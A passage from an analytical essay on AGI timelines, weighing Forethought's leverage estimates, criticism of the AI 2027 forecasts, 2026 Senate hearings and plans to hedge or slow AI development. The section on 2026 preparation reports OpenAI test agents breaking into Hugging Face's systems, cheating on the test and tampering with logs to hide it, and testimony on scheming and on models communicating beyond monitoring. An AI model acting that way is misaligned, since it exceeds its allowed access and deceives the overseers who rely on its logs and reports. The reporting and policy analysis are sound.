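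The estimates for later dates depend heavily on China. For 2027, Taylor gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and China 10%. For 2045, Taylor put these at 35% and 50%. Both forecasters thought a decisive Chinese advantage had about a 50% chance of leading to extreme concentration of power, much higher than the chance if the United States had the advantage. MacAskill and Taylor had originally expected later dates to come out best, and changed their minds partly because they had underestimated China's effect.

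The comparison between 2027 and 2035 depends most on the least certain figures. Most of the gap comes from the last two rows of the table. Taylor described the numbers in both rows as guesses, and MacAskill was "particularly un-confident" about the last. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main drawback of early AGI, but 2035 is only 5 to 8% better than 2027 in the first row. A milder concentration, such as power held by 100 people, does affect the third row.

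The estimates also assign almost no value to a good future unless it is close to the best possible. Many people would be satisfied if humanity avoided takeover, dictatorship and other catastrophes. For them only the first two rows matter, and 2035 is 4 to 6% better than 2027, which is too small a difference to affect anyone's plans.

MacAskill and Taylor don't rely heavily on their numbers either. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 look best. They consider the method more important, and it is sound, because preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better.

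### Researchers and funders trying to prevent a takeover

If Forethought's estimates are right, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in 2035 would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. Early work also has to make up for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive early. At Greenblatt's 25% probability of early AGI, it would have to reduce the risk by 3.9 to 4.5 times as much as later work to be worth as much. The range would be 7.4 to 8.5 times at a probability of 15%, and 3 to 3.5 times at 30%.

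Whether work aimed at early AGI is worth more depends on who is doing it. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would achieve at least 1.5 times as much if AGI came early, so it thinks they have more leverage in 2027. At Greenblatt's 2025 probabilities, they would have needed to achieve four or eight times as much to justify focusing on early AGI, and Forethought doesn't claim that they could.

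Funders have more reason to favour work aimed at AGI in 2035. They can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, because new organisations take time to set up and researchers take time to train. With more time, they can build up both gradually, and they might eventually pay for AI systems to do the research, which would need no recruitment and could all be equally skilled. Forethought concludes that work to prevent a takeover has the most leverage if AGI arrives in 2 to 10 years, with the earlier part of that range best for direct work and the later part best for funding.

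The argument about AI researchers may already be going out of date. In spring 2026, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that AI agents had completed parts of straightforward safety projects that would have taken a person a day to a few weeks. The main obstacle was the agents' poor judgement, and Greenblatt sometimes compensated by having them work much more thoroughly than necessary. If money can buy useful safety research this way before 2028, funders have more leverage on early AGI than Forethought assumed. Funders would still need experts to choose the agents' tasks and check the results.

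The safety community might have six times its present resources in 2035 and still make less difference than it does now, because others would have solved the problem without it. Forethought expects governments and other donors to be spending much more on preventing AI takeover by then, and expects the risk itself to be lower.

### Work to improve the future without a takeover

Forethought tentatively recommends that people with this second aim focus on AGI arriving in more than ten years. Their work is wasted if AI takes over, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if AGI comes later, because safety researchers would have learned more and slower progress would make it easier to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. However, early AGI could be safer in one respect, because today's models learn from human writing and so acquire a detailed understanding of human values,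 which a later kind of AI might not.

The lower risk of takeover with later AGI can justify only a limited preference for working on it. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% in 2027, a later date can raise it to 100% at most, which makes the same improvement to the future worth 25% more. If the chance is 50%, a later date can at most double the value. People in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and Forethought expects them to lose influence if governments or Chinese companies take control of AI development. Someone who expects to have half as much influence in 2045 as in 2027 should prefer to work on early AGI unless they think the chance of a takeover in 2027 is above 50%.

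The recommendation is especially weak for work on preventing coups. Taylor thought that if the United States gained a decisive advantage, the risk of a coup there would be 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. Multiplying each figure by the chance of such an advantage gives a total risk of about 19%, 5.5% and 2.5%. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce it by more than nine percentage points in 2027 but only just over one in 2045. No plausible difference in the chance of takeover is large enough to offset that gap. The case for work aimed at later AGI is stronger for problems that need years of study first, such as how people with very different values could share power fairly.

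### What the break-even calculation leaves out

The calculation counts every outcome after 2028 as "late", including AGI never arriving, but few projects are useful across that whole range. In August 2025, Greenblatt's forecasts implied a 15% chance of full automation before 2029 and a 30% chance from 2029 to 2032. To match a project useful only in those four years, early work needed twice the leverage, rather than the 5.7 times needed to match one useful in every late outcome.

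Early work can also be useful later. Forethought gives the example of researchers who prepare for early AGI and then, if it doesn't arrive, apply their skills to other problems. If early work keeps a fraction *s* of its value when AGI is late, the condition becomes

$$\frac{L_{\text{early}}}{L_{\text{late}}} > \frac{1-p}{p + s(1-p)}$$

With *s* at 30%, the multiple falls from 3 to 1.6 for a probability of 25%, from 5.7 to 2.1 for 15%, and from 2.3 to 1.4 for 30%. Greenblatt's changes of mind would then have altered far fewer decisions. Work aimed at later AGI can also be of some use if AGI comes early, which would raise the multiples again.

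The calculation also treats leverage as fixed, although it falls as more people do the same kind of work and use up the best opportunities. The break-even multiple tells one person where to put the next month of work, and is a poor guide to how a whole field should divide its effort. Suppose early work would have three times the leverage of later work if both received equal effort, and that the leverage of each is inversely proportional to the effort it receives. The best share for early work is then

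$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)}$$

This is 35% when *p* is 15%, 50% when it is 25% and 56% when it is 30%. Greenblatt's August revision would have justified moving about 15% of the field's effort to later AGI, although under the simple rule everyone would have switched. Delaney suggested finding out how much effort already goes to each date. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the next person should work on early or later AGI.

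Finally, some work is meant to change *p* itself. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows AI down, and that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months. He argues that most people doing nontechnical safety work have chosen projects that are unlikely to produce results that soon. He wants them to press AI companies to slow down voluntarily, or lobby California's government to make them, and to turn to the federal government only after a serious AI incident. He still wants some researchers to work on controlling early automated researchers, in case AI development doesn't slow down.

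A pause appeals most to people who see little hope of a good outcome if AGI arrives in 2027. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it that year. Someone with this view would expect ordinary safety research to do little to make early AGI go well, but would think that delaying AGI could help a great deal.

Forethought estimates that AGI arriving in 2035 rather than 2027 would add 30 to 50% more value even if the risk of takeover stayed the same, but a pause until 2035 might not add that much. Forethought prefers 2035 partly because it expects that if AGI comes later, AI will have been harder to improve, and will therefore also improve more slowly once AGI arrives. A pause doesn't make AI any harder to improve. Companies could keep accumulating chips during it, and progress afterwards might be as fast as it would have been in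 2027, or faster. People would have more years to do safety research and prepare institutions, but they might not get the slower progress that Forethought expects to help governments respond.

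## What did planning for 2027 cost?

People who took AGI by 2027 seriously have faced three complaints: that their warnings damaged the credibility of AI safety once forecasts moved later, that early dates pushed people into hasty decisions about careers and money, and that those dates drew effort away from work that takes longer to produce results. Officials and commentators did cite GPT-5 and the revised forecasts to argue against warnings of imminent AGI, but there is much less evidence that this changed policy. The evidence on personal choices and neglected work consists of a few individual cases.

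### GPT-5 as an argument against the warnings

Some members of Congress had begun to take AGI seriously shortly before GPT-5 came out. At a House committee hearing in mid-2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, and Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said this level of awareness would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

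GPT-5 gave people who disagreed a new argument. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that on 9 August, two days after the model's release, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the full post with approval. In it, Sacks said the doomers had expected one model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he wrote, five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking each other. He thought AGI was overhyped but allowed that the situation could change.

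August 2025 was too early to test *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals in 2025, and AI doesn't take over research until 2027. Close competition in August 2025 therefore fitted both the scenario and Sacks's view. He also argued that models needed people to set their goals, prompt them heavily and check their work. That was a better argument at the time, but it is much weaker now. By September 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026).

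Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further than Sacks and wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If "imminent" meant within a few months, he had a point. But that year's evidence, including GPT-5, was far from disproof, since it only lowered Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 from 25% to 15%.

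Gary Marcus made a similar case in the New York Times, writing that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote" and that governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations. He gave no forecast of his own in the essay, but when Wildeford asked on social media about AGI in 4 to 15 years, Marcus replied that they might agree on 8 to 15. Readers of the essay could easily have missed that Marcus, one of the best-known critics of AGI forecasts, thought AGI might arrive in the 2030s.

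Company leaders were also changing how they talked. In January, Altman had been confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. By the summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term", as Goldman reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025). Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but now urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, suspected Altman was trying to avoid regulation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the name didn't matter because companies were still trying to build systems smarter than any human.

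### Were forecasters just kicking the can?

The revised forecasts led to a second round of criticism. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described Kokotajlo and his colleagues as "backpedaling", and other outlets made the delay look larger than it was by comparing a mode with a median. More seriously, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* compared AGI forecasters with Elon Musk, who has repeatedly postponed his own predictions, and asked when reasonable adjustments become the same mistake repeated.

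One way to test the complaint that forecasters only ever postpone AGI is to check whether the forecast date gets closer. In December 2022, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about four and a half years away. In January 2026, using dates collected by the AI Futures Project, it was about five years away. The complaint was fair at that point, because three years had passed and the forecast date was no closer. It no longer fit by April 2026, when his median was only a little over three years away, and the team moved its dates earlier again in November.

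Some short-range predictions failed. In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but by September the share across the industry was far lower. Missing such a clear deadline is a better reason to distrust a forecaster than revising a median forecast. Anthropic later came close to the predicted figure, with Claude writing 80% of the code its engineers merged in 2026.

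### Did any of this change policy?

Sacks and Krishnan had influence over American AI policy, so their use of GPT-5 mattered. But the administration already favoured selling AI chips abroad before GPT-5 came out, and had agreed a large chip deal with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, so GPT-5 can't have caused that decision. Sacks also had other objections to AI safety advocates. In November 2025 he blamed public dislike of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Better forecasts would not have answered that complaint, which was about money and motives.

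Politicians in Washington also kept listening to the warnings. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, in an article on its July 2026 follow-up, which proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. At a congressional roundtable in April, members of both parties had discussed their fears about AI, including existential ones (*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to brief senators privately, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

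The clearest case is Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He said there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. He asked senators to require much more openness from AI companies and to move computing power away from AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic were each using about half of their computing power for AI research, and he suggested 10% as an example of a lower share (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

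*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports objections from senators, but none about his record. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents act unchecked. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause.

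A few days later, former AI company insiders warned New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, as Gioino reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026). Even Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who criticised "alarmism" that month for coming without solutions, said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system to China, according to Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026).

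This is good evidence that the revisions did not permanently discredit the warnings, but they may still have done harm. Congress was paying attention in September largely because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Without the hack, Kokotajlo might have had a less receptive audience. If officials had not spent late 2025 dismissing imminent AGI, Congress might have acted before the hack rather than holding a hearing after it, though nobody has shown that it would have.

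Evidence about the wider public is weaker still. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) recalls that an audience laughed when he asked at a book talk why activists who fear human extinction and those who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other. He thinks few outsiders take the first group seriously. But he blames how they communicate, such as burying a warning under dry qualifications, and doesn't mention missed dates. One audience's reaction also can't show whether trust has fallen.

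### How much should a missed date hurt a forecaster?

The fairest penalty depends on how confident the forecaster was. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally. A sceptic gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by some deadline, and the other forecaster gives it a higher chance, *p*. If the deadline passes without AGI, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the second forecaster is the better guide:

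$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+0.95}$$

The reader's trust in the second forecaster, which starts at 50%, then changes as follows:

| Chance the second forecaster gave | Trust if AGI doesn't arrive | Trust if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 83% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

Someone who gave an event a 25% chance should lose very little credibility when it doesn't happen, because they thought it probably wouldn't, whereas someone who gave it 90% should lose most of theirs. This is the best answer to the charge of crying wolf. It works much better for Greenblatt, who gave fast automation 15 to 25% in 2025, than for a chief executive who announces a date without a probability.

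*AI 2027* stated its uncertainty from the start, and Astral Codex Ten told readers at launch to treat the story as a fast scenario. But people saw the title first, and the year in it looks like a deadline. *AI 2027* had no note at the top explaining its dates until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Even in 2026, Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had tried to depict what was most likely, though "we could debate" whether that meant the median or the mode. The forecast was honest, but including the note in April could have prevented much of the confusion.

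Most people don't apply Bayes' rule to warnings either. If a forecaster gives 20% chances to ten separate dangers and is right about the odds, about eight will never happen, and the public may remember eight false alarms. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 put the chance that misaligned AI would disrupt or end ordinary life within a year at perhaps 20%. If this hasn't happened by November 2027, people will probably tell Shlegeris he was wrong, even though he thought it was four times as likely not to happen.

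People can learn something from a forecast that gets the date wrong, which they couldn't do if forecasters avoided error by giving no date. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 only a 6% chance of coming true, yet he thought the company deserved some credit for making a prediction at all.

### Careers and savings

Kokotajlo provides the clearest example of a forecast of early AGI affecting someone's financial plans. In February 2024 he wrote, "I expect to need the money sometime in the next 3 years". His reason was that he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50% by then. This doesn't show that he lost any money, and the three years don't end until February 2027.

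There is little evidence beyond cases like this that 2027 forecasts led many people to abandon degrees or spend their savings. It is also hard to know what those who did would have done without the forecasts. A student who left university for an AI company in 2025 may have been worried about AGI, but the industry was also growing fast and offering very good jobs.

The harm from a hasty choice depends on whether people can reverse it. Suppose a 30-year-old stops paying $10,000 a year into a pension in 2025 and 2026, and the money would have grown by 5% a year. At 65 they would have about $108,000 less. If they kept the money, they could close the gap by paying in about $21,500 in 2027. Recovering would be much harder if they had spent it, or had left a medical course that would not take them back. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving soon has good reason to keep some money accessible,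 but much less reason to do anything that would leave them badly off if AGI doesn't arrive soon.

### The book and the research that didn't happen

There is slightly better evidence that people neglected work that takes years. Toby Ord decided in 2021 that there was no time to write a second book. By his own estimate of how long books take, it could have been influencing people by 2026. This looks like a loss, but he used the time for other things, including the work on reasoning models that shaped several forecasts. He also made the decision well before 2027 became a widely discussed date.

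A more direct example is that some funders reportedly refused to support genetic research on human intelligence because they expected AGI to come first. This account comes from someone who wanted the research to go ahead and didn't name the funders or the sums. If a funder would have refused anyway for ethical reasons, AGI forecasts made no difference. If the forecasts were decisive, they have so far delayed a project that might take 20 years by a year or two. That could still be serious if the researchers have moved on to other fields.

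Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the health company Lirio, made a broader complaint. He told Goldman that promoters of AGI "draw resources away from more concrete applications". In Goldman's report, he gave no example of a product that lost funding. His complaint also differs from the one about safety work, because most of the money that companies spend pursuing AGI goes into building AI, not into making it safe.

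### What early preparation was worth in 2026

Some people who had prepared for dangerous AI when little of it existed turned out to be useful. METR sent staff to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR's president, Chris Painter, described the incident at the September hearing. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, including by interfering with logs.

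Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, testified alongside him. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing goals of its own. Hobbhahn told senators that scheming had been a subject of thought experiments before large language models, and that researchers were now seeing it in practice. If nobody had built up this expertise in advance, Congress would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's own account.

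The benefits were limited, though. The preparation helped people understand the incident but did not stop it. According to Kokotajlo, the agents had apparently had some alignment training and reasonable scores on alignment tests. METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises and could investigate only one of several incidents. When Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways that people could not follow, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen it in an OpenAI model the year before. They still had no reliable way to monitor it.

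Not all of this can be credited to the 2027 forecasts, also because testing models for dangerous behaviour makes sense whether AGI is two years away or fifteen. Some useful preparation requires no view about AGI. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, told the same hearing about an attacker who used AI to try thousands of passwords on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A short deadline probably made some safety researchers work faster, but planning for 2027 helped only where their work would otherwise have come too late.

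### Why the verdict keeps changing

In November 2025, a critic of planning for 2027 had a strong case, because *AI 2027* had moved its own forecasts back by years and progress was well behind its scenario.

By late 2026, the scenario looked much better, and Todd ranked it among the most accurate forecasts of the previous 18 months. It had predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues, who again expected 2027 to be the decisive year, called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

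The critics may still be right. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people overreacted to METR's report on Anthropic. The report is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that an automated researcher would soon match experts in other fields. Matching them may need data from those fields, and many people who expect AGI later had always doubted that this would happen soon. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and extent. Someone can be right to warn that AI will automate research but wrong by many years about what follows.

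We may not know right away at the end of 2027 whether AGI has been built, since a company could build it without announcing it. More importantly, the outcome won't show whether people planned well. Preparing for a 20% chance of AGI can be the right decision even if AGI doesn't arrive. If it does arrive on time, people who bet everything on 2027 may still have been reckless.

It is fairer to judge these decisions by what people could have known at the time. Correcting mistakes in the first *AI 2027* timelines model cut its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%, using Lifland's estimates and the time-horizon method. A plan worth twice the resources put into it if the coder arrived by then, and nothing otherwise, would be worthwhile at 55% but not at 30%. Anyone who adopted such a plan because of the uncorrected model made a mistake that better checking would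 have prevented, whatever happens in 2027. Lifland's published forecast was more cautious than the model, so people who read that instead had less reason to make this mistake.

### What would show a real cost

The best evidence on credibility would be surveys that asked the same people the same questions before and after GPT-5 and the January 2026 headlines. If trust in AI safety researchers fell most among people who had heard of the 2027 forecasts, the forecasts probably did some damage. Records showing that a bill lost supporters who said they changed their minds because AGI was late would be stronger evidence than another social media post by an official.

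To study personal choices, researchers could follow people who gave up degrees or savings because of AGI and compare them with similar people who did not. They would need to record people's reasons at the time, because anyone asked in 2028 will already know how things turned out. Funders could publish a list of the projects they turned down because AGI seemed too close, and check a few years later which ones got funding elsewhere. The most worrying finding would be that a funder rejected a safety project proposed in 2023 because it would take three years, and that people needed it in 2026.

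## How did strategists hedge across timelines?

A funder who rejects every three-year project because AGI seems close is betting on one date. Hedging means choosing a set of actions that does acceptably well whether AGI arrives in 2027, in 2035 or much later, even if some other set would have been better for the date that actually comes. People planning AI safety work had four main ways to do this:

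- **Work that helps at any date**, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour.
- **Dividing effort**, so that some people prepare for early AGI and others for late AGI.
- **Plans with a trigger**, which people prepare now and carry out only if they see a particular warning sign.
- **Buying time**, by slowing AI development so that AGI is less likely to come early.

Dividing effort often costs less than it seems to, because leverage falls as more people do the same work. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and the value of preparing for either case grows with the square root of the number working on it:

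| Researchers on early AGI | Researchers on late AGI | Value if AGI is early | Value if AGI is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The even split achieves 71% of the best possible result at either date, although each case gets only half the researchers.

### Why Ord recommends a broad forecast

Hedging is worthwhile only if the date of AGI is uncertain. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay Forethought published in March 2026, Toby Ord argues that it is. He thinks people should stop debating whether AGI will come soon or late and instead spread their forecasts over a wide range of years.

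His main reason is that well-informed people still disagree even though they all respond to new evidence. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally capable people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. But in a disagreement between equals, the other side is right about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to judge all their arguments.

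One way to combine two forecasts is to average them according to how much one trusts each:

$$P = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2$$

For example, if one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 10%, someone who trusts them equally should say 35%. Someone who gives the first forecaster four times as much weight should say 50%.

Ord also points out that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. In the forecast he cites, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was 2028, but he saw only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when AGI would arrive. He thinks this would be a better summary than "4 years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

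Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is probably a later milestone than automated AI research, which explains part of the gap between his forecast and the AI Futures Project's.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the experts deserve equal trust. Todd compared recent forecasts and found that some groups had done clearly better than others, at least over 18 months. Ord also wrote before METR's report on Anthropic, which should shift a broad forecast as well as a narrow one. But the disagreement he described persisted after the report. In late November, Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040.

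### What follows for one person and for the whole field

A broad forecast doesn't justify officials planning for whichever date suits them best. They also can't wait for the experts to agree, because Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AGI is almost here, when only crude responses would still be possible.

Ord thinks slow projects are often still worth choosing for individuals. If someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to pay off, he guesses that it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AGI arrives first. A person's best option is often several times better than the next, so it can lose a lot of its value and remain the best. Some slow projects also grow on their own. For example, Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people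 have since joined.

Ord also warns against fitting plans too closely to the present. By 2035, there may be new people in government, different companies in the lead, and different technology. The design behind today's language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. He suggests spending less time on daily AI news and being slower to compromise one's values to please whoever is in charge now.

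Ord recommends that the field as a whole put somewhat more effort into preparing for early AGI than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do far too little of this. AI safety specialists may already do so much that they are betting on early AGI, which he considers too much, though he admits it is hard to know how their effort is divided.

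Greenblatt disagreed in a comment on the forum version of Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks most people should focus on early AGI, partly because work on that scenario has more leverage and partly because he expects it to remain fairly useful if AGI comes late. In his experience, work meant for late AGI is less useful if AGI comes early. If he is right, a field that leans heavily towards early AGI is better hedged than a count of its projects would suggest. His argument is plausible for research on controlling AI systems, but less so for recruiting students or building new institutions.

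Another commenter thought the field was badly hedged against early AGI because so few people were trying to delay it. The sooner AGI comes, the less likely researchers are to have worked out how to make it safe. The commenter had also seen almost no research explaining how to solve AI's other problems if AGI came soon.

### Can a field spread itself too thin?

The square-root example assumes that even a little work is worth something, but some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. If preparing for each case takes at least 60 researchers, a field of 100 that splits evenly will be unprepared whenever AGI arrives. It would do better to assign 60 researchers to one case and the other 40 to smaller projects. A field of 120 could prepare for both cases.

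Funding fewer projects fully is safer than giving every project half of what it needs. The same is true of a person's time. Someone who splits the week between building a monitoring tool for today's models and doing a PhD may finish both too late, while two people could each finish one in time.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends this kind of specialisation. In May 2026, its co-founder Benjamin Todd argued that AI research could be automated within a few years, but that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest date. 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* recommends that people weigh the urgency of the risks against their career stage. A senior government official has influence now and may have less after an election, while a new graduate has little now and could gain much more by 2032.

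A year earlier, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) had announced that the organisation would concentrate on AGI instead of covering many different causes. It called this "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and acknowledged that people who expected AGI later might disagree. The bet is consistent with the later advice, because one organisation can concentrate on AGI and still help different people prepare for different dates, as long as others continue the work it gave up.

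Specialisation can still go wrong if everyone chooses the same timeline. Each person may have a good reason to prepare for early AGI, but this could leave nobody preparing for AGI in 2035. Somebody has to track how many people are preparing for each timeline, and that is mostly a job for funders and career advisers because they see many people's plans.

### Preparing to regulate

Governments can hedge by improving their ability to act before they decide what to do. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate competently. The government will then have more options if the need for regulation becomes clear. If AI progress stalls, the government will have paid for some expertise it didn't need, but it won't have held back a harmless industry.

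More information about AI companies would help for the same reason. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies publish how far they have automated their own research. Outside experts could use this information to forecast the effects of that automation, and governments could respond sooner. It would be useful whether automation was one year away or ten, and would help people notice if the date was getting closer.

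The British government has tried planning for several futures at once. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that officials developed in 2023 to help policymakers deal with uncertainty about AI. Officials did not publish the originals until April 2025, by which time a lot had changed. Such scenarios let officials check whether a policy would work in more than one future, but they have to be recent to be much use.

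Waiting until the need for regulation is clear also carries the risk that people won't agree it is clear until it is too late to act, and Winter and Bullock's strategy can't remove that risk.

### Which warning sign, and how early?

A plan with a trigger avoids some of this argument by setting out in advance what would justify acting. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early example, proposes that AI developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that AGI companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is harder to agree on which capabilities are dangerous enough.

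In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a more specific trigger in *How to pace the US frontier*. The team was confident that the United States should slow AI development aggressively by roughly the time a company has an Automated Coder. The members' median dates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to start slowing aggressively at once, but all wanted the government to begin with moderate trials.

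The team gave good reasons not to wait for the trigger. The government might change its mind, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that the Automated Coder had arrived. Starting early would also give officials practice.

A trigger works only if it leaves enough time to respond. In one of the team's examples, AI goes from the Automated Coder to AGI in 18 months at full speed. The equipment to check that countries are obeying an AI agreement would take one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If work began only when the Automated Coder arrived, the equipment might be ready anywhere from six months before AGI to six months after. Governments would also need time to negotiate, so preparation has to begin before the trigger occurs.

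Hedging also requires someone to keep watching for signs that plans should change. The AI Futures Project revised or graded its forecasts four times between December 2025 and August 2026, and introduced the April update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Regular updates let other people adjust their plans without relying on headlines, although the same few people make the forecasts and propose the policies.

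In August, the team wrote that if the Automated Coder was very near, it would be good to slow down aggressively right away. In November, after moving its forecast dates earlier, the team called for an industry-wide pause. This followed its own plan, but the team was acting on a forecast, before the Automated Coder had arrived. Acting on a forecast gives more time to respond but risks a false alarm.

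### Four ways to slow American companies

The August proposals start with what the government could do almost immediately and move on to options that need more preparation:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training better models.
2. **Limits on computing power.** Companies might have to use 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave 5% for improving their models, compared with the roughly half that OpenAI and Anthropic were using for AI research.
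3. **Older models for research.** Companies could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
4. **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors with access to a company would estimate the danger from its work, and the government would require it to stay below a set level.

The team recommends choosing the second or third option, but not both. It thinks the fourth would be best if it worked, because companies would have a reason to make their systems safer as well as slower. But the fourth option depends on assessors' judgement, which companies could try to sway through pressure and a hostile government could abuse. It is much easier to check how a company uses its chips.

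A risk limit that sounds strict can also allow a lot of danger. The team's example is an average of about 1% a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1-(1-0.01)^{3\times 18} \approx 42\%$$

This is close to the 40% the team thought might be achievable while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. If slower development stretched the same period to 30 months, a limit of 1% a month would allow a total risk of about 60%, so the government would have to lower the monthly limit to benefit from the extra time.

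The team estimates that the United States could gain only about a year by acting alone. American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, so they would take longer than that to catch up if the Americans stopped. An international agreement might gain years or even decades, but it would be harder to set up, and unused chips could make progress very fast if it collapsed.

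### A plan to reach 2040

The AI Futures Project had described such an agreement in July in *AI 2040*, which it also calls Plan A. Like *AI 2027*, it is a detailed story, but it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten describes how the two governments could agree in the late 2020s to control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect. Inspectors could find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Neither country would have to trust the other, because each could see what the other was doing with nearly all its computing power.

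AI then improves under a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, which people can still control in secure data centres. These systems spend years working on how to make superintelligence safe.

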